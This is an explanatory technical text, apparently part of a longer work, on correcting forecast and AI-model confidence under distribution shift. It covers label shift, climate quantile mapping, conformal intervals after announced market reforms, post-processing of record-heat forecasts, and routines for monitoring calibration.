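Afrin and Shihab tested this on language models that estimate whether another model's answer is correct. In a simulation designed so that weighting had to matter, ordinary Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.324. Estimated weights lowered it to 0.256, as good as the true weights. In a milder simulated shift, weighting barely changed the score (0.231 instead of 0.232), because a single Platt scaling could fit the old and new inputs equally well.

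Separate corrections for each kind of input, like those for clear and cloudy nights, can also make reweighting unnecessary. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options, such as categories for support tickets. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,065 questions was only 0.073, partly because two errors offset each other. The model was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. If users started asking only 12-option questions, the ECE would rise to about 0.22 without any change in the model. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, while fitting a separate temperature for each question type lowered it to 0.039.

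### Label shift: moving the log-odds

When only the frequency of the outcome changes, every probability needs the same shift in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose fraud rises from 10 to 30 percent of payments. The base odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. A payment with a calibrated fraud probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3.9 gives odds of about 0.96, so the new probability is about 0.49. In Platt scaling, this changes the constant A but not B.

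The formula assumes that frauds look just as they did before, and that honest payments do too. This assumption also lets the developer estimate the new base rate without labels. Suppose the detector flags 60 percent of frauds and 10 percent of honest payments. At the old base rate it flags 15 percent of all payments. If it now flags 25 percent, then

0.6 × rate + 0.1 × (1 − rate) = 0.25,

so the rate is 30 percent. For scores that take many values, developers often use an iterative method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It corrects the scores using the current guess of the rate, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles. In this example, the guesses run from 10 percent to 13.5, then 17, and eventually reach 30.

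Other changes can be mistaken for a change in the fraud rate. Suppose fraud stays at 10 percent, but during the holidays honest customers buy unusual things, and the detector flags 21 percent of honest payments. It again flags 25 percent of all payments, so the method again estimates that fraud has tripled. It raises the probability that a flagged payment is fraudulent from 40 to 72 percent. The true probability has fallen to 24 percent, so keeping the old figure of 40 percent would have been more accurate.

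In Afrin and Shihab's simulation of pure label shift, the iterative method improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Knowing the true base rate would have improved it to 0.173. The same method made results worse on real changes of task, described below.

### Concept shift: why only new outcomes help

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new setting from unlabelled data alone. If a model gives the same confidence for every question in a new set, its accuracy could be, for example, 25 percent or 75 percent, and the unlabelled data would look the same either way. Any correction would therefore produce the same confidence in both cases and be at least 25 points off in one of them.

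Even overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. Suppose a calibrated model gives 25 percent confidence to half its answers and 75 percent to the rest. In a new domain, the relationship between confidence and accuracy reverses, so the model is right on 75 percent of its low-confidence answers and 25 percent of its high-confidence ones. Its accuracy is 50 percent in both domains, but every stated probability is now wrong by 50 points. When Afrin and Shihab simulated a reversal of this kind, Platt scaling had a Brier score of about 0.31 with or without weights, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50 percent.

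A small batch of new outcomes helps a developer tell which kind of change has occurred. If the valley forecast's error on each kind of night is the same as before, only the mix of nights has changed, and reweighting will work. If the error on clear nights has grown from 5 degrees to 7, the old outcomes for clear nights no longer apply. The developer then has to collect new ones and can learn from them with a short window or a decaying average.

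### Correcting climate projections

Climate scientists can't wait for new outcomes before correcting their projections, because someone planning a reservoir needs a corrected projection for the 2080s now. The relationship between the model's output and the actual climate may change before then.

They also lack forecast-outcome pairs. A climate simulation of 1990 doesn't try to predict the weather on 5 May 1990. It produces a plausible sequence of days, and only the statistics of that sequence should match reality. A regression of observed days on simulated ones would find almost no relation beyond the seasons. Climate scientists therefore compare whole distributions, most often by quantile mapping:

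1. Take a projected value and find its rank among the model's own values for a past period, such as 1981 to 2010.
2. Replace it with the observed value that had the same rank in that period.

A projected value x is corrected to F_obs⁻¹(F_model(x)), where F_model and F_obs give the share of past simulated and observed values at or below a given value. If 27 degrees was hotter than 90 percent of simulated summer afternoons, and 30 degrees was hotter than 90 percent of observed ones, a projected afternoon of 27 degrees becomes 30. Unlike adding a constant, this can correct hot, cool and typical days by different amounts. It needs extrapolation for temperatures outside the range of the past simulation.

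The method assumes that the model's bias at each temperature will stay constant as the climate warms. Changes in snow cover can make this assumption false. Suppose April in the valley averages 8 degrees, but the model keeps snow on the ground for too long. The snow reflects sunlight, so the simulated average is only 5 degrees, and the correction adds 3. By the 2080s, the snow is gone by April in both the model and the real valley. The real and simulated averages are now both 10 degrees, but the correction still adds 3 and gives 13.

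Quantile mapping can also distort the warming a model projects. Suppose observed summer temperatures average 17 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, while the model's average 15 with a standard deviation of 6. If both are normally distributed, the mapping halves every departure from the model's average, so 4 degrees of projected warming become 2. Whether that is an error depends on why the model varied too much. If the simulated soil dries out too easily and exaggerates every hot spell, the model may exaggerate the warming too, and halving it could be an improvement. If the extra variation comes from the model's day-to-day weather, there is no reason to halve the long-term trend.

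Trend-preserving variants, such as quantile delta mapping, avoid this distortion. They calculate how much the model's value at each rank changes between the past and the future, and add that change to the observed value at the same rank. In the summer example, the model's median rises from 15 to 19, so the corrected median is 17 + 4 = 21 degrees, which keeps the full 4 degrees of warming. For rainfall, the method multiplies by the ratio of the future value to the past value instead of adding the difference, so the result can't fall below zero.

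Preserving the model's trend is a good idea only if that trend is right. In the snow example the trend is wrong, because 3 of the model's 5 degrees of April warming come from losing snow that shouldn't have been there. The trend-preserving correction gives 8 + 5 = 13 degrees, the same wrong answer as before.

Nobody has observations from the 2080s, so climate scientists test these corrections on pairs of models. They treat model A's simulation of the past as the observations and use it to correct model B. They then compare B's corrected projection for the 2080s with A's. If A was 2 degrees warmer than B in the past and is 2.5 degrees warmer in the 2080s, assuming a constant bias leaves an error of half a degree. Repeating this for many pairs shows how large such errors can be and which variant of the correction has the smallest errors.

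The test's weakness is that climate models share some code and simplifications. If all of them keep snow for too long, their differences may stay constant while their common bias changes, in which case the test will make the correction look safer than it is.

AI developers face a similar problem when people can check a model's easy answers but not its hardest ones. They could fit the correction on easy questions and test it on hard ones, using a stronger model's verdicts in place of the missing outcomes. The analogy is untested, and the test would miss any mistakes the two models share.

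### Moving a grader's correction to another domain

Afrin and Shihab's audit of graders is the most thorough test of these remedies on language models. Each grader stated the probability that an answer was correct. The audit covered eight domains, including school mathematics, programming, summarisation and trivia designed to mislead, with 40 answers in each. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. They set aside 16 labelled answers from the new domain to see what a developer could achieve with a few labels from that domain.

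The main experiment covered 448 combinations of grader, old domain and new domain, using eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in the Brier score compared with the raw output, and how often the correction made the score worse.

| Correction | Labels come from | Change in Brier score | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
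| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, reweighted | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for label shift | One other domain | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | Seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers in the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Reweighting had no effect because the domains hardly overlapped. The classifier separated one domain's questions from another's almost perfectly, so no old question stood out as similar to the new ones, and all of them got nearly equal weights. The same procedure had worked in the simulation, so the problem was probably the lack of overlap rather than the code. The label-shift adjustment failed because moving from mathematics to summarisation changes far more than the share of correct answers.

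Temperature scaling probably transferred better than Platt scaling because it depends less on the old domain. It can only move confidence towards or away from 50 percent, while Platt scaling also fits a constant that reflects how often the grader's answers were correct in the old domain. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the correction gave every answer nearly the same probability, close to the old domain's accuracy.

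The large improvements reflect the graders' poor raw scores as much as the quality of the corrections. The raw Brier score averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 the graders would have scored by always answering 50 percent. Even the best correction in the table lowered the average only to about 0.24. Much of the gain must therefore have come from reducing extreme confidence, which helps in almost any domain when the raw output is this bad.

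Better graders had less room to improve, and corrections borrowed from another domain hurt their scores more. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw score was 0.299. Borrowed Platt scaling made it worse by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55 percent of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the raw score was 0.232, and borrowed Platt scaling made it worse by 0.052. Platt scaling fitted on 16 local labels improved it by 0.052 and never did harm. Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive, which is fair because the audit included only one frontier model and 24 test answers per domain. But one would expect the trend, since a correction that borrows the wrong base rate does more damage to an already good forecast.

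In the audit, the difference in accuracy between the old and new domains only weakly predicted the harm from a borrowed correction. Its correlation with the change in the Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero, and it dropped to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. Afrin and Shihab also derived a strict rule that rejects a borrowed correction only when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. With a limit of 10 points and 1,024 labels per domain, the rule caught 13 percent of the corrections that exceeded the limit. Measuring accuracy in the new domain takes labels anyway, and 16 are enough to fit a temperature that beats every borrowed correction in the table.

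Better average scores also didn't guarantee better decisions. In one test, a user accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 50 percent. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many confidence scores below that threshold, so the user accepted only 37 percent of answers instead of 74 percent. The average loss from the decisions rose by 44 percent.

### Altered text and unfamiliar questions

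Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration tends to get worse when the data shift. More recent tests measure how much of a correction's benefit remains after a shift.

Khan and Misri changed only the form of the text in four sets of questions, using six alterations such as adding typing errors, cutting off the second half or putting everything in capitals. They corrected the confidences with a histogram map, which groups answers by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group. Capitals did the most damage, lowering Laya's accuracy from 68 to 50 percent and raising its calibration error, averaged over question types, from 0.170 to 0.260.

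| Correction applied to text in capitals | Laya | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Map fitted on clean text | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Map fitted on text in capitals | 0.116 | 0.091 |

For Laya, the old map gave an improvement of 0.091, or 63 percent of the 0.144 that a refitted map gave. For a version of the model fine-tuned on similar questions, the old map gave only about 38 percent of the refitted map's improvement. The correct answers had not changed, so a person would hardly notice the difference. The archive contained no text in capitals, so reweighting it could not have closed the gap.

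The correction also helped less on entirely new sets of questions. When Khan and Misri tested the temperatures for each question type on randomly chosen questions, the calibration error fell from 0.143 to 0.073. When they left out one of the seven sets at a time and tested on it, the error fell only to 0.099, and it rose on two of the sets. Across 33 versions of the model, the correction helped 31 in the random test but only 21 when a set was left out. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so the left-out sets probably resembled the others more than a company's new customers resemble its old ones.

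Another option is to train the model to be better calibrated and hope that this carries over. Jin and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on general questions made two of four models worse on multiple-choice questions. They also fine-tuned the models on the same general questions with an objective that discourages concentrated probabilities. This lowered the ECE on multiple-choice questions for all four, most of all for Mistral-7B, from 0.335 to 0.082. But Mistral's accuracy also fell, from 59.8 to 51.6 percent, which can't happen with temperature scaling, and a plain temperature still did better for OLMo.

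*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 30,000 mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The models stated their confidence before working on a problem and again after answering. The reward compared the first confidence with how often the model solved that problem over several attempts, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. The table gives the results for a 30-billion-parameter model, using the second confidence. GPQA contains difficult science questions, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge.

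| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before calibration training | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| ECE after | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| Accuracy after | 82% | 58% | 57% | 5% |

The training helped on every task, and calibration on GPQA was almost as good as on mathematics. Perhaps a model that has learned to judge its own reasoning can do so in science too, while judging whether it remembers an obscure fact is a different skill. On SimpleQA, the ECE was 0.399, which is what a model would have if its confidence averaged about 45 percent and it was right 5 percent of the time. A developer who had tested the model only on mathematics and GPQA would not have expected such a large error.

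The model's confidence on SimpleQA still partly separated correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.673. A correction fitted on labelled SimpleQA questions could therefore remove most of the overconfidence while keeping the answers in the same order of confidence. But only one answer in 20 was correct, so 50 labelled questions would include two or three correct answers. The developer would need several hundred labels to estimate more than the overall accuracy.

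### Changes with a known date

Some changes in the world happen on a known date. On 1 October 2021, Australia's electricity market started settling payments for every five minutes instead of every half hour. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, set 90 percent intervals around a simple forecast of the daily price in New South Wales, using the errors from before the reform. Left unchanged, these intervals contained the actual price on only 206 of the next 400 days, or 51.5 percent.

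Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which widens intervals after misses and narrows them after hits, does not use such a date. Li studied two ways to restart a method when the date arrives.

The restarted quantile discards all errors from before the change and sets the half-width of the interval at the 90th percentile of the errors since. It needs at least two such errors, so its first two intervals are infinitely wide unless the developer keeps the old interval for those days. Restarted ACI keeps the old errors. On the date of the change, it resets the half-width to the 90th percentile of all errors so far, then triples its step size for ten forecasts before gradually returning it to normal.

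The two methods have different guarantees. The restarted quantile's guarantee applies to the next interval. If the errors are independent, the interval's chance of containing the outcome differs from 90 percent by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of errors since the change. Li's bound on the average difference is about 11 percentage points for 49 errors and 5 for 200. Li also proved that no method can beat this rate in the worst case, even if it knows the dates of the changes.

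Restarted ACI guarantees that the share of misses over a finished period approaches 10 percent at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of intervals in the period. The proof uses the same telescoping sum as for ordinary ACI, started at the date of the change, and requires the errors to be bounded but not independent. The guarantee doesn't cover the next interval, so it suits an auditor reviewing last quarter's intervals but not an electricity trader about to place a bid.

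Li simulated a change that moved the forecast errors by five standard deviations. The table gives average distances from the target in percentage points.

| | Next interval, 50th forecast after the change | Share of misses, first 50 forecasts | Next interval, 50th forecast, if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted quantile | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Restarted ACI | 6.5 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| ACI without a restart | 8.1 | 9.2 | 6.1 |

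Each restart did best on the measure its guarantee covers. Nearly all the benefit of restarted ACI came from the larger steps. Resetting the interval without larger steps made the share of misses slightly worse than with ordinary ACI, because the errors available at the reset all come from before the change. A developer who already runs ACI can therefore get most of the gain by temporarily raising the step size.

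If the announced change turns out not to matter, the restarted quantile is off by 3.6 points (last column), while an interval based on all past errors would be off by only 1.0. In general, the error in the width grows by at most a factor proportional to the square root of (all errors)/(errors since the restart). With 300 old errors and 100 new ones, the square root is 2. For restarted ACI, a needless restart did no measurable harm, and coverage stayed at 90 percent. Restarting on slightly the wrong date also did little harm. After the large simulated change, coverage was about 89.5 percent with a restart seven steps early and 87.4 percent with one seven steps late.

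Frequent restarts do more harm. Li tested them on intervals for daily changes in bond yields, restarting the quantile after each of 38 interest-rate decisions by the US central bank. The decisions were typically six to seven weeks apart, so the method collected only about 31 trading days of errors before each restart discarded them. On the tenth day after a decision, it was off by 12.8 points on average, while five methods that ignored the dates were off by 6.8 to 8.8.

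Most of the nine announced changes Li examined were also small. Eight were reforms of electricity markets in the United States and Australia, and one was an interest-rate decision. In simulations, restarting ACI didn't help when the 90th percentile of the errors moved by up to about one standard deviation, but clearly helped from about 1.9. Only Australia's five-minute settlement, with a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, was large enough that the available data could reveal the expected gain over ordinary ACI, which was about 2 points in the simulation. On the actual prices, the best method ignored the date of the change and combined many copies of ACI with different step sizes.

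The Australian case also shows that restarting on an announced date can't replace continued updating, because the date may mark only part of the change. Fifty days after the reform, every method Li tested, including the restarted quantile, had an interval that would have covered less than half of the remaining days, so most of the disruption came later. The 400 days ran until November 2022 and included that year's surge in energy prices, which probably reduced coverage more than the new settlement rule did.

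AI developers also know some dates in advance, such as the start of a tax year or the day a new law takes effect. Nobody seems to have tested restarts for language models, but the results suggest restarting only the correction for questions the change affects. If tax rates change on 1 January, an assistant that quotes the old rates will be wrong about tax, but its other answers will be no less accurate. Developers may not have to wait for new outcomes, because the new rates are public by December. They can write tax questions with the new answers, run the assistant on them, and have a correction ready by 1 January.

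## Correcting rare and unprecedented cases

A developer can prepare a correction for new tax rates because the rates are public before they apply. For a heat wave hotter than any on record, the developer has no such advance information, and no past pair of forecast and outcome shows how the model errs in such heat.

A correction can be right on average and still fail in rare cases. Suppose a weather service issues 1,000 temperature intervals at the 90 percent level, and 900 of them contain the outcome. Coverage could still be only 60 percent on the 50 days with the hottest forecasts (30 of 50) if it is 91.6 percent on the other 950 days (870 of 950).

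A modest bias can produce such figures. Suppose the corrected forecast for the valley has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and its interval extends 3.5 degrees either side. On ordinary days the interval contains about 92 percent of outcomes. On the hottest days, dried-out soil makes the station 3 degrees warmer than the corrected forecast on average, and the same interval contains only 60 percent. These days make up a twentieth of the data, so they shift the average error by only 0.15 degrees and barely change a correction fitted to all days. The service could fit them separately, but there are only about 18 a year, and all of them may be cooler than the next record-breaking day.

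The example selects hot days by their forecasts, which the service knows in advance. Selecting them by their outcomes would make even an ideal forecast look bad, because the forecast was often too low on days that turned out extremely hot. If temperatures vary by 5 degrees and an ideal forecast has a typical error of 2 degrees, its 90 percent intervals cover only about 81 percent of the hottest 5 percent of outcomes. This may explain some of the shortfall on extremes that Asch and colleagues found after conformal correction.

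### What each method does beyond its data

Suppose the hottest forecast in the valley's record is 33 degrees, the hottest outcome is 36, and the model now predicts 37.

| Correction | Corrected forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 degrees | 40 | The bias stays the same |
| Regression: 6 + 0.9 × forecast | 39.3 | The line continues beyond the data |
| Quantile regression forest | At most 36 | Nothing hotter than the past record will happen |
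| Average outcome of the most similar days | About 35 | The nearest past days are near enough |

A quantile regression forest uses many decision trees to group past cases with similar predictors, then builds its forecast from the outcomes in the groups that match today's case. Its forecast can't exceed the hottest of those outcomes, which is a serious limit in a warming climate. Vannitsem and colleagues describe two remedies, one of which fits a standard probability distribution to the forest's output so that the upper tail can extend past the record. The other applies the forest to temperature anomalies instead of the temperatures themselves.

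Similar-case methods have the same limit. They also return the nearest days without warning, however different they are, unless the developer sets a maximum distance. Regression can at least forecast a record, but its fitted line may be wrong at that extreme, and 39.3 degrees will be too high if the weather model exaggerates extreme heat.

Extrapolation is harder to notice with an AI system's confidence. A temperature of 37 degrees is visibly outside the valley's record, but a system can report 90 percent confidence on a question unlike any in the archive. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression will all correct that 90 percent just as they would for a familiar question.

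### EMOS on record-breaking heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* tested what EMOS does to forecasts of unprecedented temperatures. Across all land areas in 2022, the study compared ECMWF's physics ensemble, both raw and corrected with EMOS, with two uncorrected AI ensembles from Google, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2). The EMOS coefficients were fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, separately for each grid cell and lead time. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. All forecasts were compared with the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its forecasts.

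The table gives results for three-day forecasts, except that the last row covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

| | Raw physics | Physics with EMOS | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS over raw physics, all days | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score over raw physics, records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records forecast for each one observed | 0.68 | 1.39 | About 1.05 | 1.03 |
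| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

EMOS improved the Brier score for records, but it took the ensemble from forecasting too few records to forecasting too many. It missed few records partly because its distributions extended too far. The study suggests that the normal distribution's tail is too heavy for record heat. Outdated coefficients could also have contributed, since ECMWF usually upgrades its model once or twice a year.

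A second study makes outdated coefficients a less likely explanation. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, refitted EMOS continually on the latest 60 forecasts and found the same fault. They checked forecasts of daily maximum temperature up to seven days ahead against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For the physics ensemble, EMOS improved the CRPS by 20 percent but made the Brier score for records 6 percent worse. The ratio of forecast to observed records rose from 1.09 to 2.81 for the physics ensemble and from 0.37 to 1.97 for FGN. The excess was greater when records were broken by a wider margin. Corrected FGN forecast 6.7 times as many cases as occurred of temperatures at least one local standard deviation above the old record.

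This problem can have little effect on the overall score. Suppose a record lies 6 degrees above the forecast and the correct standard deviation is 2 degrees, so the chance of a record is 0.13 percent. If EMOS sets the standard deviation to 2.5 degrees instead, the forecast chance rises to 0.82 percent, six times as high, but the expected CRPS worsens by only 1.4 percent. Wang and colleagues found a real case with the AI model Pangu-Weather. Two versions of EMOS, one fitted on three years of data and one on 60 days, had almost identical CRPS (0.793 and 0.796), but the three-year version predicted 1.85 times as many records as occurred and the 60-day version 2.93 times as many. The two versions also used different formulas, so the longer window may not be the only reason for the difference.

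Directly correcting the probability of a record worked better. Wang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to FGN's probabilities after EMOS, fitting it to the latest 60 forecasts over all land areas. The ratio fell from 1.97 to 0.97, and the Brier score for records improved by 11 percent. Pooling data from the whole globe gave each fit about 1,200 record cases on average, whereas a single station would have had almost none. However, the method gives the probability for only that one threshold, and a good global ratio can hide regional errors. A neural-network correction in the same study had a global ratio of 1.07, but its week-ahead forecasts still predicted 1.7 times as many records as occurred in places where the old record is only slightly above ordinary hot days.

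### Why an earlier study favoured physics-based models

The finding that AI ensembles forecast record heat better seems to contradict *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026). The paper compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all days in 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate. But on the roughly 249,000 cases of record heat, cold or wind, the physics model was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

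The AI models in that study each gave a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 34 and 40 degrees are equally likely and the record is 38, the best single forecast by this measure is 37, below the record. An ensemble can show a 50 percent chance of a new record. A single run of a physics model produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict 40.

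The main comparison also counted errors only on days when a record fell, so it ignored false alarms. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated it for 2022 with several scores. Zhang was also the lead author of the April study. The physics model again did better when only record days counted, but not consistently when false alarms counted too. It forecast 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65 percent of those forecasts were false alarms. The AI model Aurora forecast 0.38 times as many records as occurred, with 29 percent false alarms, but it missed 73 percent of the records, compared with 47 percent for the physics model. The choice of score may not fully explain the physics model's advantage, because it also did better in the April study when Zhang and colleagues compared cases in which both models forecast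 a record.

Another difference is the data used as truth. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When the October study used ERA5 instead, the advantage of GenCast and FGN shrank, and at some lead times the raw physics ensemble had a better Brier score for records. The AI ensembles again did better than the raw physics ensemble when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with FGN 10 percent better on records three days ahead.

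Results for other ensembles are similar for heat, but less clear for wind. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution above a threshold. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better with the threshold at the old record, and 55 to 62 percent better with it two local standard deviations higher. However, only 28 cases reached the higher threshold, and much of the gain came from giving low probabilities to records that did not occur. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and still rated physics-based models as better at forecasting records. But the review excluded preprints, and almost all the tests of records it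 covered used single AI forecasts rather than ensembles.

The evidence now favours AI ensembles for record heat, at least over the physics ensemble of 2022, but it doesn't settle whether AI models can extrapolate in general. The most useful result for anyone correcting a model is that Biegert and colleagues traced most of the differences in score to miscalibration, which a correction can remove, while the models carried similar amounts of information about extremes. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) corrected single AI and physics forecasts in the same way and found the AI forecasts more informative about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. They fitted the corrections to the same data they used for scoring, so a correction fitted beforehand would improve the forecasts less.

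### Guarantees for cases and for groups

Without further assumptions, no method can produce useful intervals with guaranteed 90 percent coverage for every individual case. Suppose tomorrow's combination of heat, humidity, wind and soil moisture has never occurred before. The record is then compatible with such days reaching 35 degrees or 45, and a method will issue the same interval either way. To guarantee coverage whatever the truth is, that interval would have to include practically every possible temperature. Assuming that similar days have similar errors makes a useful interval possible, but the record can't confirm that assumption for a day unlike any in it.

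A developer can guarantee how likely an interval is to contain the outcome for a group of cases if they name the group in advance and have past cases from it. If the past errors and the next one are statistically alike, the next is equally likely to have any rank in size. With nine past errors, the next has a 10 percent chance of being the largest of the ten, so an interval that extends by the largest past error on each side of the prediction has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome. With eight past errors, no finite interval can guarantee 90 percent. A 99 percent interval needs at least 99 past errors.

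The 90 percent guarantee holds on average across the sets of errors a developer might have recorded. With nine recorded errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about 9 points, and with 99 by about 3.

Groups can overlap. If a case belongs to two groups, using the wider of their two intervals preserves both guarantees, though the intervals will often be wider than necessary. For probabilities, the developer can add a term for each group to Platt scaling:

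corrected log-odds = A + B × raw + C₁ × (in group 1) + C₂ × (in group 2).

With an ordinary, unpenalised fit, the average corrected probability in each group then equals the observed frequency in the fitting data.

Naming groups in advance matters because a search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance. Among 1,000 groups of 50 cases each, about 25 will show coverage of 80 percent or less if the true coverage is 90 percent everywhere. "Days when a record falls" can't be one of the groups, since nobody knows when the forecast goes out whether a record will fall. The developer can instead calibrate the probability of a record, as Wang and colleagues did.

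### Dangerous requests, small groups and new tasks

Suppose one request in 10,000 to an AI assistant seeks help with building a weapon. A random sample of 2,000 labelled requests then has an 82 percent chance of containing none. A classifier that gave every request a probability of zero would have a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0001 but miss every weapon request. The developer needs to label extra requests that the classifier scores highly, weight them back to their true share, and check calibration near the threshold at which the assistant refuses. Adversaries can still make this calibration out of date by rewording their requests.

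Small user groups have too few labels to fit their own correction, so a developer has to pool data across groups, as weather services pool data across stations. Vannitsem and colleagues describe a method that calibrates each threshold on the most local region that contains a set number of cases. An AI developer could start with one customer's tax questions and, if there were too few, add those of similar customers.

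Partial pooling gives a group's own record more weight as that record grows. Suppose accuracy across all groups is 80 percent, and individual groups typically differ from that average by 10 points. A single right-or-wrong outcome has a standard deviation of 40 points, so the overall average should count as much as (40/10)² = 16 outcomes. If a group has 20 checked answers and 60 percent are right, its estimated accuracy is (20 × 60 + 16 × 80)/36, or about 69 percent.

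A simpler form of pooling has worked on language models. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, a temperature fitted on seven other domains did almost as well on average as one fitted on answers from the target domain.

A task that is new for one customer may have many similar cases in other customers' records. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and AIFS forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, though it was roughly twice the region's maximum in the training data. They cite the explanation that the models had learned from similar events in other regions. By contrast, the AI model FourCastNet predicted the strongest tropical cyclones poorly when its training data contained no strong ones. A developer should therefore look for comparable tasks among other customers before treating a task as unprecedented.

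When a case has no precedent, weather services can draw on physical or expert knowledge. For example, experts designed the decision tree in ecPoint, a system that corrects rainfall forecasts worldwide according to the type of weather. Physical knowledge has also helped AI weather models. Messori and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather to drive a detailed physics model of the July 2023 floods in northern China. Forecasts of extreme rain were useful 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model drove the detailed model. Security specialists might similarly limit the confidence a language model can state about an unfamiliar type of software flaw. Nobody seems to have tested such limits as part of a confidence correction.

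Widening the uncertainty is easier. Doing this for AI weather models raised coverage of extremes, though not quite to the target, and the EMOS results show that too much widening produces false alarms. The equivalent for a language model is to move its confidence on unfamiliar tasks towards the accuracy the developer would expect before seeing any results.

The last resort is a human forecaster. AI companies similarly send low-confidence answers to human reviewers, but this fails when the confidence correction is wrong for a rare case. If an assistant has a corrected confidence of 90 percent on a new kind of task but is right only 60 percent of the time, a rule that sends answers with confidence below 80 percent to a reviewer will send none of them. A safer rule would also send an answer to a reviewer when fewer than nine checked cases resemble the question, because a guaranteed 90 percent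 interval requires at least nine.

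## Monitoring the correction and deciding when to withdraw it

A correction that once helped can begin to do harm, and users who see only the corrected numbers have no way of noticing. After deployment, the developer therefore needs a routine to repeat, perhaps every month:

1. Score the raw output, the corrected output and a simple baseline on the same new cases, none of which went into fitting the correction.
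2. Draw a reliability diagram for probabilities or a rank histogram for ensembles, to see what kind of error remains.
3. Split the results by group, lead time and model version.
4. Test whether performance has changed by more than chance would explain.
5. Keep the correction, update it, refit it or withdraw it.

The usual baseline is the average frequency of the outcome in the past record, which meteorologists call climatology.

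### Why calibration error alone misleads

Always stating the average frequency gives a calibration error of zero but is nearly useless. A fifth of the Platt fits in Afrin and Shihab's audit did almost the same thing.

A proper score exposes the problem. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

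To compute them, the developer groups the cases by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, f. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which no forecaster can change.

Suppose an assistant gives 90 percent confidence to 50 answers and 60 percent to another 50. It gets 40 of the first 50 right (80 percent) and 20 of the second 50 (40 percent), so its overall accuracy is 60 percent.

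| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence (90 and 60) | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| Corrected (80 and 40) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.200 |
| Always 60 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |

The last two rows tie for the lowest calibration error, and the raw confidence has the highest. But even the raw confidence has a better Brier score than the constant, because it separates good answers from bad ones.

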